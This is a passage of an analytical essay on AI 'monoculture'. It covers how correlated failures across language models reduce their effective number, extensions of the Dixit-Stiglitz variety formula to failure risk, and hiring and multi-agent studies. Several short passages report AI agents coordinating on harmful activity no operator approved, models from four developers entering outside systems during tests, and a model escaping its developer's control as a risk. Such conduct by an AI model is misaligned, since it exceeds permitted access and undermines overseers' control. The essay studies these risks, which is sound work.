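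The table gives the average r from these studies and what three models would be worth at that level.

| Source | What the models did | Average r | Effective number of three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues | Judged claims (different families, internal measure) | 0.26 | 2.0 |
| Kohli | Judged how sentences relate | 0.39 | 1.7 |
| Begin and colleagues | Chose between two answers (different families) | 0.40 | 1.7 |
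| *Shared Item-Level Error* | Estimated quantities | 0.59 | 1.4 |
| *FinGREAT* | Classified financial passages (two leading models) | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| Spiro | Forecast events | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The values of r vary with the task and the measure at least as much as with the models, so frontier AI has no single r. Without the forecasting result, which is excluded for the reason given above, three models are equivalent to between 1.2 and 2 independent models.

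### Hard questions or shared flaws

All of these figures could be high simply because some questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) develop this objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, using the same two leaderboards. Garg had also worked on Kim and colleagues' study. They found that the models agreed far more than each model's accuracy alone would predict. When they also allowed each question and each answer option to have its own difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Because they treated each option separately, a tempting wrong answer also counted as a kind of difficulty.

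They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. Whether a set of models counts as a monoculture therefore depends partly on how much agreement the analyst considers normal.

But Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions that expose it look hard, and the shared failures don't show up as excess correlation. To show this, they analyzed OpenAI's models alone and found almost no excess correlation. Adding other companies' models changed the difficulty estimates and revealed the similarity among OpenAI's models. Among the more varied models on Hugging Face, they found two clusters that corresponded more closely to the models' developers than to their strengths. They conclude that there is some monoculture on Hugging Face, and that the Helm data can't settle the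 question.

Kohli used the disagreement among the 100 people who labeled each item as an independent measure of its difficulty. Difficulty measured this way explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall, and only 7% on one set of items. This is evidence against the objection, although an item that is easy for people can still be hard for every current method of building AI.

If two models miss the same questions, a user gets little protection from consulting the second, whether the questions are hard or the models had the same training data. The cause does matter to someone deciding whether to build another model. A new developer with different data may avoid a mistake that came from shared data, but will probably repeat one that comes from the problem itself.

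### When every model fails

Researchers can measure total failure directly instead of inferring it from r. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%. With so few joint failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but the gap between the predicted and observed rates grew steadily as Chen added models.

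Chen explains the gap with a statistical model close to the shared-draw one, in which there are some questions that all the AI models get wrong, and the models fail independently on the rest. He also proves that correlations between pairs of models can't determine how often three or more fail together, so ten models with a pairwise r of 0.25 could all fail together on one question in 40 or one in 4,000.

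The format of the questions mattered more than their subject. On multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, the models never all missed the same question. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and asked for written answers, every model failed on the same ten. With four options, some of 50 or more models will be right by luck, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often all models would fail in ordinary use, where nobody supplies a list of answers.

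Using different models still does some good. On one set of questions, Chen compared three models of similar quality with three attempts by the best single model. The different models had an r of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for the repeated attempts, and combining the different models gave accuracy about 2.7 percentage points higher. On another set, where the models were more alike, the gain was smaller and could have been due to chance.

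Differences between models can also predict which ones are less likely to fail together. For *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), Tieman and Markou collected answers from 38 models to open-ended requests and compressed them with ordinary file-compression software. If two models' answers compress much better together than separately, the models share patterns in how they construct text. Pairs that shared fewer patterns also shared fewer wrong answers on all ten subsequent tests, though the relationship was modest. Measuring how much the answers differed in meaning did not improve the prediction. Under majority voting, groups of five models chosen for this kind of difference gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups of equal ability.

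### The same applicants, rejected again

The studies so far use test questions, but in 2022 Rishi Bommasani and co-authors asked what happens to people when many institutions use similar systems. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits them with a measure of how often different systems reject the same person, and with the hypothesis that this happens more often when the systems share components.

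*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real decisions, using records from pymetrics, a company whose software screened 3.4 million applicants for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and an algorithm for each position compared their results with those of the employer's current staff. On average, the algorithms advised against 42% of applications, which usually meant rejection.

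At this average rate, about 3% of people applying to four positions would have failed at all four if the decisions had been independent, but 10% did. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% failed at all ten, compared with about 0.02% if the decisions had been independent. Bommasani and colleagues' own baseline, which allows for some positions being harder to get than others, was also below the actual rates at every number of applications. They ran the same analysis on an earlier experiment in which researchers had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies that did not share one screening vendor. Rejections in that experiment were roughly independent.

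These were not language models, and part of the correlation came from the input. Pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and used them for every application in that time, so one poor set of results could count against someone at several companies. Weaker applicants may also apply to more positions. Still, when Bommasani and colleagues scored a sample of about 900 applicants with 495 of the company's models, every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. The difficulty for applicants was reaching an employer whose model would have favored them.

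Kim and colleagues simulated a similar market using language models. When 20 firms each chose a model at random and interviewed its top quarter of applicants for the same job, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the rankings had been random and independent, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates any sensible firm would reject, so the gap reflects both shared errors and shared good judgment.

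### Incidents at several developers

AI agents can also fail together when they act. Tieman and Markou mention a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused. If agents are near-copies of one another, hundreds of them provide little more independent judgment than one, just as ten copies of Llama were equivalent to only 1.4 independent forecasters.

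The same year, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered outside systems during tests. Similar training could be the cause. All four developers reward models for completing tasks, and a model trained this way may learn to treat a boundary as an obstacle. But the developers also run similar tests. If several of them ask a model to break into a practice system while leaving a route open to the real internet, the incidents may have more to do with the tests than with any flaw the models share. One company's disclosure also gives the others a reason to search their own records, so similar cases would emerge at about the same time.

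The disclosures alone aren't enough to estimate r, which also requires knowing how often each model stayed within bounds under the same conditions. Developers could find out by running one another's models through identical tests in a sealed environment and recording whether the models go out of bounds in the same trials.

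## What the formula leaves out when models can fail together

According to the third premise, the value of variety is a reason to prefer many models to one even when the concern is failure. Dixit and Stiglitz never offered their formula for that purpose. In the introduction to their 1977 paper, they set aside the mean-variance model that investors use to choose a portfolio, along with models of location and product characteristics, because the results involve transport costs or "correlations among commodities or securities" and are hard to interpret in general terms.

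A mean-variance investor wants a high average return and a low variance. If she divides her money equally among several shares, the variance of her portfolio follows the same formula as the variance of several AI models' average error. With four shares, it falls to a quarter of a single share's variance if the correlation r between them is 0, falls to five-eighths if r is 0.5, and doesn't fall at all if r is 1. Dixit and Stiglitz set the mean-variance approach aside, so their formula leaves out the insurance that this approach measures.

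Nothing fails in the model they chose instead. Every firm that pays its fixed cost delivers what it makes, and V depends only on the amounts delivered. This simplification was sensible for studying whether markets offer too many kinds of product, because it let them state the answer in terms of ordinary demand elasticities. But as a result, the CES function does not include r.

### Number and scale in the capital market

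Stiglitz had also worked on the other approach. The 1977 paper cites his February 1975 technical report on the capital market, and he returned to the subject in *Monopolistic Competition and the Capital Market* (Stiglitz, 1989).

*Monopolistic Competition and the Capital Market* (2001), the version in Brakman and Heijdra's collection, tries to explain why firms care about a project's own risk, as many people believe they do, when the market for shares looks highly competitive. That market has many buyers and sellers, and nobody owns more than a few percent of most large firms. If it were perfectly competitive, a firm choosing a project could ignore the project's own risk and consider only its correlation with the business cycle, because investors would spread the remaining risk over their other shares. Stiglitz argues that shares are close but imperfect substitutes as long as their returns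 are not perfectly correlated. A firm that issues more shares then has to accept a lower price for them, like a firm in the 1977 model that wants to sell more of its product.

Looking back in 2017, Stiglitz described a market in which investors want some of every risky share, just as buyers in the Dixit-Stiglitz model want some of every product. Each firm stays smaller than it would under perfect competition to keep its share price up. If total investment is fixed, there are then more firms, and investors benefit from the extra diversification.

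Whether the market gets the number of firms right depends on how their returns are related. When risky firms have independent returns with the same average and variance, the market divides a given amount of risky investment efficiently between the number of firms and their scale. The ideal allocation would have more risky firms, but a government could not improve on the market without subsidizing them. This closely matches the 1977 result for CES preferences. When a common factor partly drives the returns, the market is no longer efficient even in this limited sense. The distortions are complicated, but Stiglitz found that the market appears to be biased toward firms whose own returns vary little.

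The result concerns returns on shares, so it applies to AI failures only by analogy, but a similar bias is easy to imagine. Suppose a company already uses a model that fails 5% of the time and wants a second one to check its work. One candidate also fails 5% of the time, and its failures have a correlation (r) of 0.75 with the first model's. The other fails 8% of the time, independently of the first model. A buyer who compares only failure rates will choose the first candidate, and both models will then fail together in 3.8% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the second candidate. The second candidate's developer would lose the sale despite having built a much better checker.

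### Two pairs of models

Suppose a developer sells one underlying model with two personalities, one brisk and one warm, and many people strongly prefer one or the other. If σ is 2, the pair is worth twice as much as either alone under the formula. But both personalities get their facts and reasoning from the same model, so r is 1. If that model is wrong about a drug interaction, a nurse who asks both personalities gets the same wrong answer twice.

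Suppose two companies train models to the same standard on different data. The models have the same price, accuracy and manner, and users can't tell which one wrote an answer. They make mistakes on different questions, but nobody can predict which. Because users have no reason to prefer either model, σ is infinite, and the formula gives the second model no value. Yet if each model fails one time in ten and r is 0, having both reduces the chance of getting no right answer from 10% to 1%.

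A competition authority that relied on σ would try hard to keep both members of the first pair on the market and let either member of the second disappear, even though it should do the opposite to insure against shared failures.

One might object that the second pair could not have an infinite σ, because if shares that are not perfectly correlated are imperfect substitutes, the same should be true of AI models. *A Competitive Entrepreneurial Model of a Stock Market* uses similar reasoning in reverse. Its conditions for firms to compete for investors' money include many entrepreneurs who make the same choices and whose outputs are statistically dependent.

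The objection holds for someone who uses both models and compares their answers. She would pay for the second model because it catches some of the first one's mistakes, and she would not drop it over a small price difference. Her demand contains some information about r, but it also reflects her tastes, and an economist who saw only her purchases could not separate the two.

Most users don't hold a portfolio of models, so their demand doesn't reflect whether models fail together. Suppose a hundred hospitals each use one model from the second pair to read the same kind of scan. Each hospital has a 10% chance of a wrong reading whichever model it uses, so none would pay extra to use a different model from its neighbors. But the chance that all hundred would misread a particular kind of scan is 10% if they all use the same model and 1% if half use each. The health ministry cares about that difference,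 but it doesn't appear in anyone's willingness to pay.

If users learned that the mistakes followed a pattern, with one model better at children's scans and the other at adults', they would choose accordingly and σ would fall. The gain would come from a better fit between model and task. The insurance is most valuable for mistakes that nobody can foresee, which are also the ones least likely to affect which model people buy.

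### Putting failures into the formula

The CES function can include failures if one specifies how often models fail and how often they fail together. The extension of the 1977 formula below is not a published result.

Suppose that n equally good models have the same price, and that K of them are working at a given moment. Buyers move all their spending to the ones that work and divide it equally. If we count the total amount of AI that their budget buys as 1, the love-of-variety formula becomes

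V = K^(1/(σ − 1))

with V equal to zero when nothing works. K now varies from one moment to the next, so we need its average effect. With three models that each fail one time in ten, the average K is 2.7 however the failures are related. If the failures are independent, all three models work 72.9% of the time, two work 24.3% of the time, one works 2.7% of the time, and none works 0.1% of the time. If the models always fail together, all three work 90% of the time and none works the other 10%.

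At σ = 4, three working models give V = 1.442, two give 1.260 and one gives 1. The average with independent failures is therefore

0.729 × 1.442 + 0.243 × 1.260 + 0.027 × 1 = 1.385

and with fully correlated failures it is 0.9 × 1.442 = 1.298. The table repeats the calculation for other values of σ. Its last column is for buyers who can't move their spending.

| σ | All fail together | Independent, spending moves | Independent, spending can't move |
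|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 7.56 | 7.22 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.52 |
| 4 | 1.298 | 1.385 | 1.265 |
| 10 | 1.017 | 1.113 | 1.008 |
| Perfect substitutes | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.9 |

When spending can move, correlation between failures lowers average V if σ is above 2, makes no difference at 2, and raises average V if σ is below 2. This is because σ determines whether each successive failure reduces V by more or less than the one before. At σ = 4, losing the first of three models reduces V by 0.18, losing the second reduces it by another 0.26, and losing the last reduces it by 1. Independent failures usually take out only one model at a time, which causes the smallest of these losses. At σ = 1.5, the first failure reduces V from 9 to 4, the second from 4 to 1, and the third from 1 to 0. Each further failure reduces V by less, so average V is higher if all the failures happen at once. At σ = 2,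 every failure reduces V by the same amount, so only the average number of working models matters.

The evidence on AI buyers suggests that σ is well above 2, so for AI models correlation probably lowers average V. But in this example, the more people love variety, the less they gain from having models that fail separately, which fits poorly with the third premise. Independent failures raise V by 11% over fully correlated ones when the models are perfect substitutes and variety as such is worth nothing, by 6.7% at σ = 4, and not at all at σ = 2, where variety triples V.

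The simplest assumption about joint failure is that all the models share a single draw in a fraction r of cases. Average V then changes linearly from the independent figure to the fully correlated one as r rises from 0 to 1. At σ = 4 and r = 0.3, average V is 1.359.

Independence can also raise average V by no more than 1/(1 − f) − 1, where f is the share of the time that each model fails. This limit is 11% when f is 10%, and about 1% when f is 1%. Average V counts an hour without any working model as one lost hour, no matter what else depends on the models. And because V can't fall below zero, it can't represent the damage a model does when it fails.

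### When spending can't move

Buyers can switch only if they know a model has failed. Unlike an outage, a wrong answer often isn't obvious. Someone who accepts a false statement about tax law keeps using the model that made it. Even in an outage, other AI companies may not have enough chips to serve everyone who arrives at once, and a business that has built its software around one model may need weeks to adapt it to another.

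If buyers have already committed a third of their budget to each model and can't move it, they get only what they had planned to buy from the models that still work. V is then K^(σ/(σ − 1))/n. The exponent is greater than 1 for every finite σ, so average V is lower when models fail independently than when they all fail together. For perfect substitutes, the two averages are equal. At σ = 4, average V is 1.265 with independent failures and 1.298 when all fail together.

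When buyers can't move their spending between models, they gain nothing on average from models failing independently. Each model works 90% of the time whether the models fail independently or together, so these buyers lose an average of 10% of their planned use either way. Independence only changes how the losses are distributed. It leaves buyers with an incomplete set of models more often, which matters if they like using the models in combination.

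σ is a poor guide to whether spending can move, because a company might switch readily over a year and still have no alternative ready on the afternoon its model goes down.

### When society dislikes risk

The calculations so far have counted losing everything one time in ten as no worse than losing a tenth of everything all the time. Most people would disagree if they were losing electricity, and they might come to feel the same about AI. Economists represent risk aversion by averaging a function of V that rises more and more slowly, such as its square root. A 50–50 chance of V = 4 or V = 0 has an average square root of 1, so someone who judges risks this way would consider it no better than a certain V of 1, although its average V is 2.

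The table converts the same three-model example into certain amounts that such a society would consider equally good. Spending can move.

| σ | All fail together | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| 2 | 2.43 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.38 |
| Perfect substitutes | 0.81 | 0.998 |

At σ = 4, independent failures are now worth 18% instead of 6.7%. The value of σ at which correlation makes no difference has fallen from 2 to 1.5, and it would be lower still for a more risk-averse society. Independence also helps when spending can't be reallocated. At σ = 4, the certain equivalent is then 1.24 if the models fail independently and 1.17 if they all fail together.

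Two societies can have the same σ, and the same models failing in the same cases, but value independence differently because one dislikes risk more. Risk aversion is therefore a third piece of information, separate from σ and r. If it is too strong, the calculation stops being useful. With a logarithm instead of a square root, a total failure has infinitely negative value, so even a tiny chance of one would outweigh everything else. A realistic calculation would have to include the fact that people could do much of the work without AI, however slowly.

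Failures can also change the best number of models. In the earlier example, society had $200 billion to spend and each model cost $5 billion to create, so the best number of perfect substitutes was one. But one model that fails 10% of the time provides only 90% of the remaining $195 billion, or $175.5 billion worth of working AI. Two models that fail independently provide 99% of $190 billion, or $188.1 billion. A third independent model would reduce the total to $184.8 billion, so two is best. If r is above 0.74, the second model is no longer worth its cost. The two leading models that classified financial passages had an r of about 0.75. Since σ is infinite throughout this example, the best number of models depends only on r.

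### Variety and steadier output

The best defense of the framework is that economists have already added risk to it. Koren and Tenreyro (2013), in *Technological diversification*, start from the fact that growth is much less steady in poor countries than in rich ones. In their model, firms combine many kinds of input, and random shocks hit each kind. As an economy develops, its firms adopt more kinds of input, which makes them more productive and less vulnerable to any one shock.

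An earlier draft, *Technological Diversification* (Koren and Tenreyro, 2007), gives two reasons why using more kinds of input makes output steadier. Each input matters less, and firms can use more of the others when one fails. One of its examples is guano, the bird droppings that farmers around the world used as fertilizer in the nineteenth century. When the reserves ran out, agriculture suffered most in countries that had not also adopted nitrates and mined phosphate. Having more brands of guano would not have helped, even if farmers had strong preferences among them, because every brand depended on the same reserves.

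If nothing fails, output per worker is the usual love-of-variety factor, n^(1/(σ − 1)). Now suppose that the productivity of each input varies independently, with variance v. For small shocks, the variance of output per worker, measured in proportion to its average, is

v/n

σ doesn't appear in this result. Four inputs instead of one multiply output by 4 if σ is 2 and by 1.17 if σ is 10, but they reduce the variance to a quarter in both cases. The elasticity determines the gain in average output, and the pattern of shocks determines the gain in steadiness.

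Koren and Tenreyro assume independent shocks to keep the exposition simple and point out that their argument works as long as the shocks are imperfectly correlated. Adding inputs then still reduces the variance, but the size of the reduction depends on the correlation between shocks, r. With n inputs, the variance is v × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n, as for the investor's portfolio. At r = 0.75, four inputs remove only 19% of the variance, compared with 75% if the shocks were independent.

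For a whole economy, Koren and Tenreyro assume that each input works perfectly until it fails, and that the failure affects every firm using it. They assume workers can then move to other inputs immediately and at no cost, but acknowledge that moving costs would make failures more damaging. They also set σ at 2 to keep average growth steady. Under these assumptions, the variance of growth equals the failure rate multiplied by the Herfindahl index (from 0 to 1) of the inputs' shares of output.

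We can apply this to AI by treating each company's models as one input and using Menlo Ventures' market shares for 2026. The index is 0.41, so if the companies' failures were independent, the variance would be 41% of what it would be if everyone used one company's models. With the same market shares but r = 0.75, it would be 85%, so we can't tell from market shares alone how much diversity reduces the variance.

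An economy whose firms use more models on average can even be less steady. Koren and Tenreyro give an example that translates easily to AI. In one country, 60% of firms use only model 1, while the other 40% use models 1, 2 and 3. In another, every firm uses models 1 and 2. The second country produces more because it has more models per firm, 2 compared with 1.8. But its output is less steady, with an index of 0.5 compared with 0.41, even though all failures are independent. This is because it gets half of its output from each of two models, while the first country gets some of its output from a third.

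The evidence fits the theory. In the 2007 draft's data for 1960 to 2000, a country with twice the income per person typically had growth about 15% less volatile. Among roughly 9,000 US companies, the larger and more productive ones had steadier sales. Rich countries and large companies differ from others in many ways besides the number of inputs they use, so we can't tell from these patterns how much of the steadiness comes from variety.

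In the main version of Koren and Tenreyro's model, households are risk-neutral and firms adopt new inputs only for profit. Lower volatility is a by-product, and households would pay nothing for it. Diversification still occurs in a version with risk-averse investors. Using lower volatility as an argument for more AI models would require specifying both how failures coincide and how much people dislike them.

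### Who pays for a backup

In *Supply Chain Resilience*, Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier (2023) examine whether firms protect themselves enough, which is the more important question for policy. In their model, each firm makes a distinct product from one critical input. It can buy the input from a supplier at home, from a cheaper but riskier one abroad, or from both, and it pays a fixed cost for each supplier.

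Companies that build applications on AI models face a similar choice. A legal research tool might run only on Claude, only on GPT, or on either one if its maker pays for the extra engineering. In Grossman and colleagues' model, some shocks break a single firm's link to its supplier, and others cut off every supplier in a country at once. For the legal tool, the first kind of shock might be a faulty connection to Claude, and the second an outage that affects all of Anthropic's customers.

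Love of variety is relevant to resilience here. If all legal tools were identical, lawyers would lose nothing when one went down, unless the others raised their prices. When the tools differ, a lawyer who relies on one loses something the others can't fully replace. The size of that loss depends on σ. With three equally good products, losing one reduces V by 33% at σ = 2, 13% at σ = 4 and 4% at σ = 10. But σ doesn't measure how often a product fails, or whether the other two will be working when it does.

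The two effects that distort the entry of new products also distort investment in backups. The first is that a tool's maker can't charge lawyers for the full benefit of having the tool available, which encourages too few backups. The second is business stealing from rivals that are down, which encourages too many. Under CES preferences, the two effects again cancel exactly, whether one country's suppliers are down or none are.

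The remaining problem is that prices above running costs lead people to buy too little from the whole group. If the government can correct this by subsidizing purchases, it should leave decisions about backups alone. If it can't, the best policy under CES is to subsidize firms that have two suppliers, because more products are then available at any time and people buy more of them. An earlier version, *Supply Chain Resilience* (Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier, 2021), adds that this subsidy is better than a policy that favors home or foreign suppliers.

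This argument for diversification comes from within the CES framework. But the subsidy corrects the effect of high prices and would not be needed if the government could correct the prices directly. The argument is close to Dixit and Stiglitz's case for subsidizing variety in general, and it does not depend on people disliking risk.

The result also depends on CES. Grossman and colleagues consider demand that becomes more responsive as a product's price rises, which they regard as realistic for many consumer goods. In that case, the sales a firm takes from rivals outweigh the benefit it can't charge for, and firms invest too much in backups. Under translog demand, which has this property, a firm that drops one of two suppliers ignores a benefit to buyers equal to exactly half of the profit it gives up. If the government also subsidizes purchases, it should tax the second supplier by its full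 fixed cost. If supporting a second AI model cost the legal tool's maker $5 million, the right tax would be $5 million under the translog and zero under CES.

Without subsidies for purchases, the two distortions work in opposite directions. Grossman and colleagues simulated an example in which each country has a 10% chance of being cut off. The best policy was a tax on having two suppliers when demand for the whole group of products was not very responsive to price (an elasticity of 1.2), and a subsidy when the elasticity was 1.7. Both the tax and the subsidy were much smaller than the full-cost tax. An official would therefore need to know the form of demand even to decide whether to encourage backups.

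Grossman and colleagues assume that the countrywide shocks are independent and say that this only simplifies the algebra. That is reasonable for their purpose, which is to compare what firms gain from a backup with what society gains. For a firm that has to decide whether to buy one, however, the correlation can settle the matter. Suppose the legal tool earns $100 million a year if it is always running, each AI provider is down 10% of the time, and supporting a second provider costs $5 million a year. If the outages are independent, the backup works during nine-tenths of the first provider's downtime and saves $9 million. At r = 0.75, it saves only $2.25 million and isn't worth having. (Both figures leave out the extra sales the tool would make while its rivals were down.)

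The maker can estimate r for outages from the providers' service records. For wrong answers, it would have to run both models on a large sample of real legal questions, have lawyers check the results, and count how often both models were wrong.

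## When more models lower risk and when they raise it

Under the CES formula, a new model that costs nothing to create never leaves buyers worse off, but it can raise or lower risk. A legal tool that can run on two providers stops only when both are down, so adding the second provider can only make outages rarer. A thief who wants to steal a dangerous model, however, needs just one badly guarded developer, and every new developer gives the thief another chance.

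An all-fail harm occurs only if every model fails, while an any-fail harm occurs if at least one does. The table gives the chance of each, and of a harm that requires two failures, for three models that each fail one time in ten. As before, the models are assumed to all share a single draw in a fraction r of cases, where r is the failure correlation.

| The harm occurs if | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
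|---|---|---|---|
| All three fail | 0.1% | 5.05% | 10% |
| At least two fail | 2.8% | 6.4% | 10% |
| At least one fails | 27.1% | 18.55% | 10% |

Correlation affects whether failures happen together, but not their average number. The last column also gives the risk from a single model. Replacing that model with three independent ones makes a harm that requires every model to fail a hundred times less likely, but makes a harm that requires only one failure almost three times as likely.

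Suppose each model has a 10% chance of failing, and the same failures can cause both an all-fail harm of size A, which occurs only if every model fails, and an any-fail harm of size B, which occurs if at least one does. Adding a second independent model lowers the chance of the all-fail harm from 10% to 1% and raises the chance of the any-fail harm from 10% to 19%. Both change by nine percentage points, so the second model reduces expected harm if A is larger than B. A third model lowers the all-fail chance by 0.9 points and raises the any-fail chance by 8.1, so it helps only if A is more than nine times B. For a fourth, A must be more than 81 times B. Correlation shrinks both effects in the same proportion, so these thresholds stay the same. Insurance can therefore be a strong reason to add a second model but a very weak reason to add a fifth.

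### Which harms are which

Losing a service that everyone needs is an all-fail harm, meaning that it happens only if every model fails, as long as people can switch to one that still works. Missing a dangerous flaw in code that several models have checked is also an all-fail harm, because one warning is enough to make a programmer look again. When three models answer a question of fact, a single correct answer helps only users who can tell which one it is. If users go with the majority, the harm requires two of the three models to fail.

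Misuse is often an any-fail harm, because someone who wants instructions for making a weapon can ask each model in turn and needs only one to answer. If each of three models wrongly answers one such request in ten, they succeed 27.1% of the time when the safeguards fail independently and 10% of the time when they fail together. Independent failures therefore help an attacker, even though they also make a second model a good checker. Irreversible accidents during development are any-fail harms too. Each new developer that runs tests like those in which models entered outside systems in 2026 adds another chance of an accident.

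For some harms, whether more models raise or lower the risk depends on the circumstances. If three models each direct a third of the trading in a market, and prices collapse only when at least two of them sell heavily at once, independence lowers the chance of a crash from 10% to 2.8%. A model that escapes its developer's control might do irreversible damage alone, which is an any-fail harm. But if two sound models can contain one that goes wrong, disaster takes two failures, and three independent models are safer than one. Software flaws are harder to classify. A criminal and the company that wants to repair the flaw each need only one model that can find it, so the outcome depends on who looks first.

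### Two firms and one algorithm

Shared mistakes can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available. The evaluators make mistakes independently, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.

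In a simplified case, three candidates are worth $100,000, $50,000 and nothing a year to either firm. A human evaluator ranks them correctly 80% of the time and ranks the best candidate last the other 20%. The algorithm makes that mistake only 7% of the time.

| How the firms rank candidates | Chance that neither hires the star | Average gain per firm | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | 4% | $73,000 | $146,000 |
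| One uses the algorithm | 1.4% | $77,550 with the algorithm, $71,050 without | $148,600 |
| Both use the algorithm | 7% | $71,500 | $143,000 |

If both firms use evaluators, each gains $73,000, but either one can raise its gain to $77,550 by switching to the algorithm. That leaves its rival with $71,050, so the rival switches too, and each firm then gets $71,500. Both firms made sensible choices, but both are worse off than when they started. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can slow down every driver.

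Overlooking the star candidate is an all-fail harm because it happens only if every firm misses her. If two evaluators each miss her 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both miss her 4% of the time, less often than a single algorithm that misses her 7% of the time. The firms' combined gain is highest when they use different methods, including the algorithm.

The paradox arises only when the algorithm is somewhat better than the evaluators. In this example, that means it overlooks the star between 4% and about 7.7% of the time. Below 4%, sharing the algorithm beats using two evaluators, and above about 7.7%, one firm would rather keep its evaluator. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly mild conditions on ranking errors, such a range exists however good the human evaluators are. The losses they calculate are small. In one example with three candidates, the firms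 lose about 4%, and in another with three firms, each gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under one standard model of ranking errors, it makes no difference whether firms share a ranking. Under another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

They left open how large the loss could get. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that firms choosing freely achieve at least half of the best possible total value, however many firms and sources of advice there are. The proof assumes that no candidate has negative value and that each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. The guarantee weakens if sources are systematically biased, and it disappears in extreme cases. They call the result reassuring, though losing half would be a disaster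 in most markets. The firms in the example above lose just under 4% compared with the best arrangement.

A monoculture can also benefit the people it judges. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) studies a market with many firms, a fixed number of jobs, and applicants who prefer some firms to others. When the firms judge independently, a good applicant whom one firm overlooks has many other chances, and with enough firms almost all the best applicants find jobs, provided wildly wrong evaluations are rare. When all the firms use one algorithm, a single bad score shuts an applicant out everywhere, so the firms end up with weaker staff.

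Applicants as a group nevertheless do better under the shared algorithm. Take 1,000 applicants and 25 firms with 20 jobs each, and assume for simplicity that scores are random. With a shared score, the 500 highest scorers get offers from all 25 firms, and each takes the job they like best. With separate scores, each firm makes offers to only about 27 people. The same number of applicants find jobs, but about 70% of them have just one offer, and it's rarely from their favorite firm.

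In the pymetrics hiring records, the algorithms repeatedly rejected the same people, but if employers fill a fixed number of jobs, some applicants will go without one whichever method employers use. According to Peng and Garg, a shared algorithm changes who is left out, and more of them are people the firms would have wanted had they known their true worth. Some applicants become more likely to get their first choice but less likely to get any job, so whether they prefer a shared algorithm depends on how much risk they can bear. A shared algorithm also reduces the advantage of people who can afford to send many applications. Peng and Garg's results don't address prejudice, which a shared algorithm could spread to every employer at once.

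### Models that learn from each other's output

Some knowledge can disappear only if every model loses it. A model trained on text that another model wrote tends to lose rare facts and phrasings, and after several rounds of this its output becomes narrow and unreliable, which researchers call model collapse. If there is only one model, whatever it loses is gone, but if there are several, a fact that one has lost may survive in another's output, and they can all relearn it from there.

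In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) tested this with small open models. They divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a model and trained each copy on its share. The copies then wrote new text, which Hodel and West pooled, shuffled and divided among the copies again as training data for the next round. They ran ten rounds and measured how well the models could still predict real Wikipedia text.

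A single model did best at first, because it was trained on all the data, but it deteriorated quickly. Sixteen models started badly and improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, four models did best. The best number of models rose with the number of rounds, and it reached 16, the most tested, when Hodel and West used a model almost three times as large. Replacing a tenth of the artificial text with real text in every round slowed the decline but hardly changed the best number.

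The limit comes from dividing the data, because each of 16 models sees only a sixteenth of the text, much as each of many firms in Dixit and Stiglitz's model gets only a small part of society's resources. In some variations where Hodel and West did not divide the data, such as combining different families of models, the single model could lose even its early advantage. Frontier developers mostly train on the same text, so their models avoid the data shortage that Hodel and West's small models had, but also lose some of the diversity that helped those models. The experiment used models thousands of times smaller than current ones, so the numbers of models that worked best in it are no guide to how many frontier models there should be.

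### Many agents, one model

Counting AI agents can overstate how many different models are in use. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of 50 agents, all running on a GPT model, choose between two roads. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents all drew the same conclusion about what the others would do. They crowded onto one road and left the other almost empty, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes if it alone had switched.

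Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not all settle on one road. People reacted differently, and in mixed groups they increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44. For this kind of congestion, 50 agents running the same model provide almost no diversity.

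*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) found that giving every user a separate agent can make the group worse off. It compared teams of agents, each serving one user, to a single coordinator serving everyone, in 77 scenarios where users' requests competed for a scarce resource. In a setting where the users were researchers sharing a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a coordinator running on the same model achieved 64%. In another setting, where agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic and the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded 70% of the time and the coordinator 85%. With shared food orders and travel bookings, coordinators honored a user's special request about twice as often as teams did.

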